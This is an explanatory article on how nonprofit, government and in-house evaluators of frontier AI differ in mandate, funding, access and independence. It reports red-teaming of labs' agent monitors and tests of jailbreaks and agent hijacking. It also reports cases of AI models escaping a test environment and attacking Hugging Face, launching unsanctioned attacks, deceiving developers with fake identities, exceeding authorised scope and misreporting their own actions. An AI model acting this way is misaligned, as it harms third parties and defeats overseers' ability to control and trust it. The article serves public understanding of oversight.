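# How nonprofit AI evaluators, government institutes and frontier labs' own safety teams differ in mandate, funding and access

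## Who tests frontier AI models, and on whose behalf?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build them and are known as frontier labs. Each new model needs testing to find out whether it could break into a computer network, act against the wishes of the people running it, or help someone make a weapon. The labs' own safety teams do most of this testing. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a few nonprofit research organisations, of which METR is the best known, test models they did not build.

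Nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and frontier labs' own safety teams answer to different people, get their funding from different sources and have different levels of access to a model's inner workings. These differences matter when reading a test result because they affect which dangers the testers looked for and how much they were free to publish.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The term overlaps with "benchmark", which in machine learning usually means a fixed set of questions with known answers. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Filan in the 2024 podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that benchmarks are often designed without a particular danger in mind. Her team starts from a "threat model", a concrete story of how something very bad might happen, and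 works backwards to an experiment.

One worry is that a model might copy itself onto rented computers and keep running there outside anyone's control. To test for this, evaluators first identify the activities it would involve, such as getting money and finding a supplier willing to rent it servers. They then turn one activity into a task that they can code, run and repeat. In Filan's example, testers tell the model to set up a new Bitcoin address on an unfamiliar computer, let it work on its own, and check at the end whether the address exists. Evaluators use harmless tasks like this because they cannot let a model commit a crime to see whether it is able to, but the substitution makes the test less realistic. Tests lose further realism because faithful ones are expensive. The most faithful test, Barnes said, might run for several weeks and use tens of thousands of dollars of computing,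 so evaluators replace it with a larger number of short, cheap tasks.

Results from such tasks need careful interpretation. A model may succeed by luck or because it saw a similar problem in training. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Barnes described a task that can be done from a researcher's laptop but not from a data centre, because a website's bot defences block the model's traffic. Human results used for comparison can mislead in the same way. An Anthropic engineer scored zero on one of METR's research tasks because they spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed.

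The Bitcoin task measures ability. Testing behaviour means asking what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave, for example whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a job. A model could be able to break into a server but never try, or could try often and badly, so it is hard to infer behaviour from ability or ability from behaviour. Testing safeguards means attacking the protections around the model. Testers try to talk it out of its refusals, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on outside scrutiny of the labs, point out that these tests need opposite conditions. A tester probing the system itself may want unlimited queries, while one checking whether a company catches abusive customers has to look like an ordinary customer,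 since special treatment would spoil the test.

Evaluators can also examine the company itself, asking whether its written risk assessment follows from its evidence, whether it monitors its own AI agents properly, and how it decides that a model is fit for release. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a lab's safety culture, and they found that outsiders with access to non-public information mostly tested models' abilities and, increasingly, their behaviour. Outsiders have since gone a little further. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

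Work of this sort goes beyond testing a model, and the usual term for both is "third-party assessment", meaning an evaluation or review by a body outside the company that built the model. Brundage and colleagues reserve the stricter term "audit" for a systematic examination that assures outsiders that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. In their view, full auditing of frontier labs does not exist yet.

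### Three kinds of evaluator

Labs' own teams do most of the publicly reported testing. When a lab releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a document reporting its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who carried out each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% themselves. This is a rough guide to effort, because the count treats a quick test and a month's work alike and leaves out anything companies and evaluators don't disclose. The gap may well be wider, since Brundage and colleagues judge that outside assessors apply only a fraction of the effort that the most sophisticated internal teams do.

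An in-house team works for the company's executives, who also decide whether to release the model. Its tests usually follow a safety framework, a published policy that sets the required protections according to the dangers measured. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Government institutes work for ministers or their equivalents. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and says its purpose is to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe. Its American counterpart (here called the "US centre" because its name has changed more than once) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. On its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and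 Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers.

METR is a nonprofit, so it answers to a board rather than to a minister or a chief executive. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and publishes its findings for the public, governments and companies. It still needs a lab's consent for work that requires closer access to that lab.

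Labs' control over access makes it harder to say on whose behalf an outside evaluator tests a model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluators usually get access because a lab has opted in or has commissioned and paid for the work, and that the lab controls the terms in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes some third-party assessments as less about checking safety claims than about providing specialist expertise or extra capacity in busy periods. An outsider hired for those reasons works for the developer much as a contractor would, whatever its legal form.

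### Where they came from

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The project announced in September 2023 that it would separate from the center, and in December it became an independent nonprofit named METR.

Governments began setting up their own institutes in the same months. The UK created a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into what was then called the AI Safety Institute later that year. The United States announced an institute at NIST around the same time. Other governments followed, and in 2024 ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, formed an informal network to coordinate their evaluations and test models jointly.

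Testing became a permanent function inside the labs as companies adopted safety frameworks. Part of the push came from the nonprofit evaluator METR, whose staff devised "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability. They published a description of these policies in September 2023, when METR still had its old name. By February 2025 METR's list of companies with published policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A company that has promised to act on measurements needs people to take them, so METR helped create the job that in-house evaluators now do.

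### Bodies that fit no single class

Brundage and colleagues listed Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, among the nonprofits in January 2026, but that label quickly went out of date. On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It has raised a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, and has a separate team building products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

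Apollo tried to protect its original aims in the new structure. One of the three seats on its board belongs to a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six, it will add a second mission director. Apollo still evaluates frontier models as a third party, though no longer as a nonprofit, and in September 2026 it was arguing for outside evaluators to have standing access inside the labs. Its product team prioritizes customers at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, a group that plainly overlaps with the companies whose models Apollo tests.

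Other testers have been businesses from the start. EquiStamp and the security company Irregular are both among the specialised evaluators that Brundage and colleagues name. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one in which the model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One lab dismissed the difficulty and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

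Large professional firms have started to enter the field too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run safety assessments of each other's systems. These meet the definition of third-party assessment, although each assessor competes directly with the company it tested.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a US nonprofit that runs pilot audits to show what is feasible and works on the standards that future auditors would apply. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026 on the principle, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies should not grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and says it is not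 really trying to be the auditor. AVERI helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, where METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute RAND and several others coordinate on shared rules. AVERI staff also helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which covers disclosures such as who the evaluator was, any limits on its access, and what it was not free to publish.

### How many people do this work

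Very few people do this work outside the labs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have "only a few hundred full-time employees" working specifically on frontier AI. Their figures, which they call approximate, are 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo and over 100 technical staff at AISI. They say the US centre has substantially fewer resources than AISI. If AISI's figure is close to 100, these numbers add up to less than 200, so the total depends heavily on assumptions about the other organisations' staffing. The estimate leaves out commercial testers. Conventional security auditors are far more numerous, but their methods were designed for ordinary corporate systems, and checks on dangers specific to AI are much less developed.

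Newer figures exist only for single organisations, and they do not change the overall comparison much. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. In June AISI still reported more than 100 technical staff. On these counts, one government employs well over half of the outside evaluators at organisations with public staff numbers.

The pool is also narrow because many of its senior people, including Barnes and Brundage, come from the labs. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some of this is hard to avoid because few people outside the labs have worked on frontier models.

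With so few staff, evaluators have to choose which models to examine. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators consider how dangerous a system might be and what they could learn from examining it, such as whether the work would let them try a new type of access. Outside organisations could not meet demand if every lab asked for the most thorough kind of audit at once, though Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage at a lower level of assurance is probably achievable. Demand will rise because Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks its signatories to obtain independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

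## What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator can be independent of the company whose model it tests, of the government, or of its funders. It can have one kind of independence and lack another, so calling an evaluator "independent" means little without saying of whom.

### Developers, governments and funders

Independence from the developer gets the most attention because the conflict of interest is easy to see. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes a commenter who called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. An in-house team lacks this kind of independence, however careful its members are, because company executives can overrule it.

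AISI is independent of developers, since no lab owns it or employs its staff, but not of the government it belongs to. A government may want the labs to invest in its country, or may use their models itself, and either could make a bad test result unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments having the necessary skill and capacity.

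Independence from funders is a separate question. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier lab employees, but a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asks some companies to cover the cost of testing their models, but it refuses payment that depends on the results, and it chooses the methods and writes up the findings itself. It also works with the European Commission on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, alongside the nonprofits FAR.AI and SaferAI, as FAR.AI announced in *From Discovery to Deployment*. SecureBio's independence therefore varies between jobs, which is a reason to judge individual evaluations rather than whole organisations.

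### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), applies to individual evaluations. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it, and the first version is dated 4 December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

The standard sets conditions on access, resources, freedom of analysis and transparency of method. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine its internals. In its own evaluations, SecureBio asks for one version as close as possible to the public release and another without safety filters or safety training, which shows what the model could do if someone got around its protections. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something important,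 it says so in its public report.

An evaluator needs enough resources, meaning computing power and time. An evaluator with two days and a fixed number of queries can run the tests it prepared but can do little to follow up a strange answer. AEF-1 therefore calls for enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.

Freedom of analysis means that the evaluator decides what to examine, how to examine it and how to present the results. The developer can still have some say. For example, SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no right to remove an unfavourable result.

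To meet the transparency condition, SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, on which version of the model and for how long. A reader can then tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. As part of the same standard, SecureBio says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, and it also addresses information that is too dangerous to publish.

The organisations that meet these conditions largely wrote them. SecureBio co-developed the standard, AEF-1, and METR staff contributed to it, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes. This isn't a serious fault, because experienced evaluators know what they need, but it may have led them to take some things for granted. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing, and asks what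 it takes to reach that position and stay there.

### Who controls the test and what it runs on

In their PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework, Adan and colleagues set three necessary conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator must be free to use its own judgement about methods and findings, and to publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time, so an evaluator that can publish freely but may lose its servers next month doesn't meet the definition.

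The framework's main distinction is between design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what to test, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Design authority can be partial, as when an institute contributes questions to a test but somebody else decides what counts as a harmful answer.

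Suppose a five-person nonprofit tests whether AI models will help a fraudster write convincing messages in Yoruba. It writes the tasks and scoring rules and chooses what to publish, so it has design authority. If a foundation gives it $200,000 for two years and it rents its own servers, Adan and colleagues would count the infrastructure as held by the nonprofit, because it controls the money for those two years. If a cloud company instead gives it $200,000 in computing credits, the staff, the test and the amount of computing might be identical, but Adan and colleagues would count the infrastructure as only partly held, because the company can withdraw the credits.

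The rule is harder to apply if the nonprofit wants to test a closed model, which it can reach only through the developer's own service. A grant would pay for the queries, but the developer could still cut off access. Adan and colleagues seem to allow for this in practice. Their study of twelve African evaluation projects rated the infrastructure behind three benchmarks as wholly external, although all three relied at least partly on provider credits, which their rule would count as partly held. METR, which relies on grants but also uses free tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models), would probably get a mixed rating.

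Counting grants as held by the evaluator is also generous, because a foundation that can decline to renew a grant has some of the same influence as a company that can withdraw credits, though it gives more notice. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and insufficient. Adan and colleagues rated two projects "high" on independence, and one of them, a speech recognition study by Uganda's Sunbird AI, depended on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. They acknowledge that none of the twelve projects had all three of computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. If continuity is necessary for independence, even the projects rated "high" were not fully independent.

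No project with design authority alone was rated above "partial" independence. This result follows partly from the definition, since the researchers acknowledge that they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The other highly rated project, a study of sentiment in South African tweets, ran on university computers and paid cloud services. Neither highly rated project depended on access to a frontier lab's closed model, so they are an imperfect guide to what METR or AISI would need.

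### Ten institutes in three joint tests

The African results might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check this, Adan and colleagues looked at the international network of government institutes, most of whose members represent wealthy countries. The network had published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and of cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. They used the published reports to record what each of the ten member institutes did in each test. This gave them 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the last test.

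The pilot report names only its three leads (the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore), so the other seven institutes' roles are unknown. In the table, "helped design" means an institute added something new to the test, such as tasks or measures, and "support" means translation, checking or analysis. If an entry doesn't mention running models, there is no record that the institute did so.

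| Institute | Pilot (November 2024) | Languages and cybersecurity (February 2025) | AI agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Support | Did not take part |
| Japan | Unknown | Led, ran models | Support |
| Australia | Unknown | Helped design, ran models | Helped design, ran models |
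| France | Unknown | Helped design | Helped design, ran models |
| South Korea | Unknown | Support | Helped design, ran models |
| European AI Office | Unknown | Support | Support, ran models |
| Canada | Unknown | Support | Support |
| Kenya | Unknown | Support | Helped design |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and this did not change as Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's institute checked answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For the test of AI agents, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to that test's design, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

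Singapore ran all the main multilingual tests on its own platform because of how the institutes organised the exercise. Restricted access doesn't explain in every case why some institutes ran models and others didn't. The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the multilingual test used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) outsiders can download. National wealth doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Canada is wealthy and also has no record of running models.

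Adan and colleagues think this arrangement may have concealed errors. In the test of AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice mistakes had little power to fix them. The multilingual exercise fits this account less well, because its scorer disagreed with reviewers most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests. The researchers don't claim that unequal control caused the errors.

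The records also come only from public documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's, so Kenya may have run tests that nobody reported. They can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or were happy to specialise in other work. The researchers judged infrastructure authority in these exercises by whether an institute ran models, which doesn't measure whether ministers put pressure on it. They built PAAI to analyse evaluation infrastructure, and it leaves out an evaluator's legitimacy, transparency and legal protection, although an evaluator that owns all its equipment could still keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

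The network has since changed its name and started advising outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to choose and run existing tests, but not how to build new ones. That is a sensible place for a newcomer to start, but an evaluator that went no further would be running tests that others designed, as the European AI Office did in the test of AI agents. The guidance addresses the scoring problem by advising evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

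### Does independence cost knowledge?

A common objection to outside evaluation is that a model's developers know it best. They know what it was trained on and how to get the best performance out of it. The network warns in its guidance that evaluators who can't draw out a model's abilities may badly underestimate what it can do, and an outsider with a few weeks' access is more likely to make that mistake than the team that trained the model. Some advocates of outside testing accept part of this objection. The Alignment Research Center, METR's original parent, told NTIA that internal evaluations are necessary where a company cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access.

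However, an evaluator needs to know about more than the model. A lab's engineers may know little about how someone would misuse a virus or which scams work in Nairobi. Outsiders can supply that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, accepts in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can also bring methodological independence.

An outside evaluator can also keep its test questions secret from the developer. A developer that has seen the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the score a poor measure of the model's ability. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares models' results on those with their results on the rest. Secrecy is hard to maintain with closed models, because an evaluator who tests one through the developer's service sends the developer its questions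 in readable form. The lab could instead hand over the model's weights, but this almost never happens. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, using hardware that hid each side's secrets from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that even this test could not verify everything and still required some trust in Google.

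The objection is therefore strongest against outsiders who get little access, and much of it goes away if a lab shares what its own team knows. AVERI's proposed levels of assurance, for example, call for more inside information as an audit becomes more demanding. An outside evaluator can learn from a lab's engineers without letting them decide its conclusions, but it then depends on the lab to keep talking to it. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on how this dependence can affect findings even without explicit censorship, because researchers may avoid results that could jeopardize their future access.

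Evaluators also get this knowledge by hiring people from the labs. This brings its own conflict of interest, since someone who hopes to return to a lab may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. But few qualified people work outside the labs, and a long cooling-off period would worsen the shortage by keeping out the people who know the newest models best.

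## What is each evaluator for, and who chooses what it tests?

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest has to decide which dangers to look for. METR, AISI and the US centre all test models for dangerous abilities, but METR does so to warn the public, AISI to inform governments, and the US centre partly to keep American industry ahead. An in-house team tests for them to tell executives whether a model is ready for release.

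### Stated missions

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, the risks they bring and how well countermeasures work. It worries most about loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests. METR thinks that once this danger is obvious, events could move too quickly for anyone to respond, so it wants to publish the evidence early. Sharing results only with a company or government would do little for that mission.

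The AI Security Institute (AISI) could in principle do its job without publishing anything, because its main audience is government. According to its *About* page, it tests models, researches solutions, and keeps policymakers in Britain and allied countries informed about new abilities and risks. The page's examples of research include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that may not), autonomy, the use of AI to influence people, and society's resilience as AI spreads. Biology isn't among the examples, but AISI has tested models' knowledge of biology and chemistry since 2024.

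The US centre has the most mixed remit. NIST lists six tasks for it, and the one closest to AISI's work is to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which gives it little reason to look for dangers that have not appeared yet. The wording doesn't rule out loss of control, though, and that risk became easier to demonstrate in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

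The centre also compares American and adversary AI systems, tracks the adoption of foreign ones and assesses the state of international competition. It looks for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and coordinates testing with other agencies.

The centre's remaining task is to represent American interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. METR and AISI claim no such role. This role can conflict with the centre's evaluations, because a foreign regulator could cite a finding that an American model is dangerous as a reason to regulate it.

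### Who sets the priorities

METR's staff choose its research, within limits set by donors and labs. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising, though donors still decide which organisations to support. Labs limit the choice more directly, because they control access to unreleased models. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models since March 2023, and it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

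AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers can change its purpose or budget. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. These ties make it likely that the government's concerns influence AISI's research agenda, but they aren't evidence that ministers choose individual tests.

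The US centre works from its list of tasks and develops its methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. These partners mostly deal with weapons, infrastructure and foreign powers, which fits the dangers on the list.

A lab's safety framework determines much of what its safety team must measure. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to separate tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) from research categories, The Decoder reported. The research categories cover dangers that OpenAI could not yet measure well, including autonomous replication and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", which OpenAI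 defines as creating unprecedented routes to severe harm, it also needs them during development.

These thresholds can redirect a team's work quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company responded by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

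OpenAI's release schedule also affects whether it updates its safety reports. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, the company decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be surpassed, but customers may keep using that model. According to Fortune (2025), the revised Preparedness Framework also allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

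A lab's priorities can also shape what outsiders test. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes four kinds of assessment that OpenAI offered outside organisations in September 2026: reviewing the company's safety arguments at each stage of development, testing critical safeguards, measuring dangerous abilities and investigating serious incidents of misalignment. The offer is broad, but the dangerous abilities it covers (chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement) are those OpenAI already tracks. OpenAI also wants to define and agree each request with the outside organisation, so an evaluator that wanted to test a model's ability to persuade people would need OpenAI's agreement.

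### The US assessment of GLM-5.2

The US centre's interest in foreign competition is clear from its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The centre, then called CAISI, finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It didn't need Z.ai's cooperation, because the company had published the weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model and ran it on the centre's own cloud servers.

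To compare models that had taken different tests, the centre used item response theory, a method from exam marking. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, assuming that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and chose the scores that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On the centre's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would solve that task about 91% of the time.

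On an overall scale based on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, the centre put GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights at its release, but still behind the best American models.

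A single score doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between tests. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading American models on school mathematics competitions, but much worse on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. It scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this test it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

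PortBench is private, so the result is good evidence against Z.ai's claim. It doesn't prove that the company's published scores came from training on public tests, because PortBench measures one kind of programming and GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on a public test, SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75.3% to Opus 4.8's 87.1%.

The centre also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a software flaw and stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The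 centre warned that anyone running the model on their own machines can remove its refusals altogether.

The centre seems to have tested GLM-5.2 fairly, although an American agency has an obvious interest in finding a Chinese competitor inferior. The centre used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, Z.ai's own prompt, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. It also reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

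The national interest is more evident in the choice of subject. The assessment compares American and Chinese progress over time, and gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) and its stock market value in July 2026 ($65 billion). Those figures are useful to an official who follows international competition, but not for judging whether the model is dangerous. The assessment contains no test for loss of control. It also reports no search for backdoors or foreign influence, although the centre's remit includes both.

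### Breadth at AISI and a new direction at METR

AISI covers a wider range of subjects, so it can combine some that a narrower evaluator might test separately. In September 2026, it reported on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated software projects. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), AISI found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

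This was both a cyber test and an alignment test, because nobody had told the model to attack. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour outside one harder to predict. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the result concerning, because the model was uncertain in its reasoning and also attacked targets it had described as real.

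METR has instead moved from testing single models to assessing whole companies. It published nine of its 15 model reports in 2025 but only two in 2026, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These counts leave out measurements that METR publishes in other forms, so they don't show that it tests less. In 2026 it also carried out two rounds of risk assessment exercises with developers, one in February and March and the other from August to October.

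In its current proposal, METR asks developers to help it answer questions about the AI agents they use internally. It wants to know what a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misbehaviour. It also asks whether agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

Testing one model just before its release can't settle these questions, because a lab's agents may have been working inside the company for months by then. The change also makes sense because models have become more capable. METR used to list finding new security exploits among the things AI systems would probably do one day, but has removed it because they can do it now. Once a model clearly has a dangerous ability, testing for ability again is less informative than checking whether the company would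 notice that ability being used.

### What only the lab can do

METR or AISI can report that a model deceives its users, but only the lab can retrain it. The lab can also act long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the public can. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. In August 2026, it paused a large run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

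The company holds these powers, and its safety staff have only part of them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version. It could also start tasks without the user's permission and try to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according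 to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

Who made the decision is only partly clear. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers raised the problem during testing. Jain explained the decision publicly, but neither her statement nor the press accounts name who made it. Formally, the decision was up to OpenAI's leadership. In November the company said that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the board committee may oversee them, which leaves open whether either did so here.

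The Preparedness Framework's thresholds don't fully explain the decision either, because they cover what a model can do, and the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were about how it behaved. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate standard for alignment, which took judgement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Deciding how much overreach to accept in return for persistence is partly a product decision, which an outside evaluator has no authority to make.

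Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He points out that the company had to drop a model the day before its developer conference, while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He doubts that it was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He worries that the next company, or OpenAI next time, may give in to commercial pressure. The decision is also less final than "scrapping" suggests, because OpenAI plans to train future GPT-6 models from the same base, and outsiders have to trust it to fix the faults.

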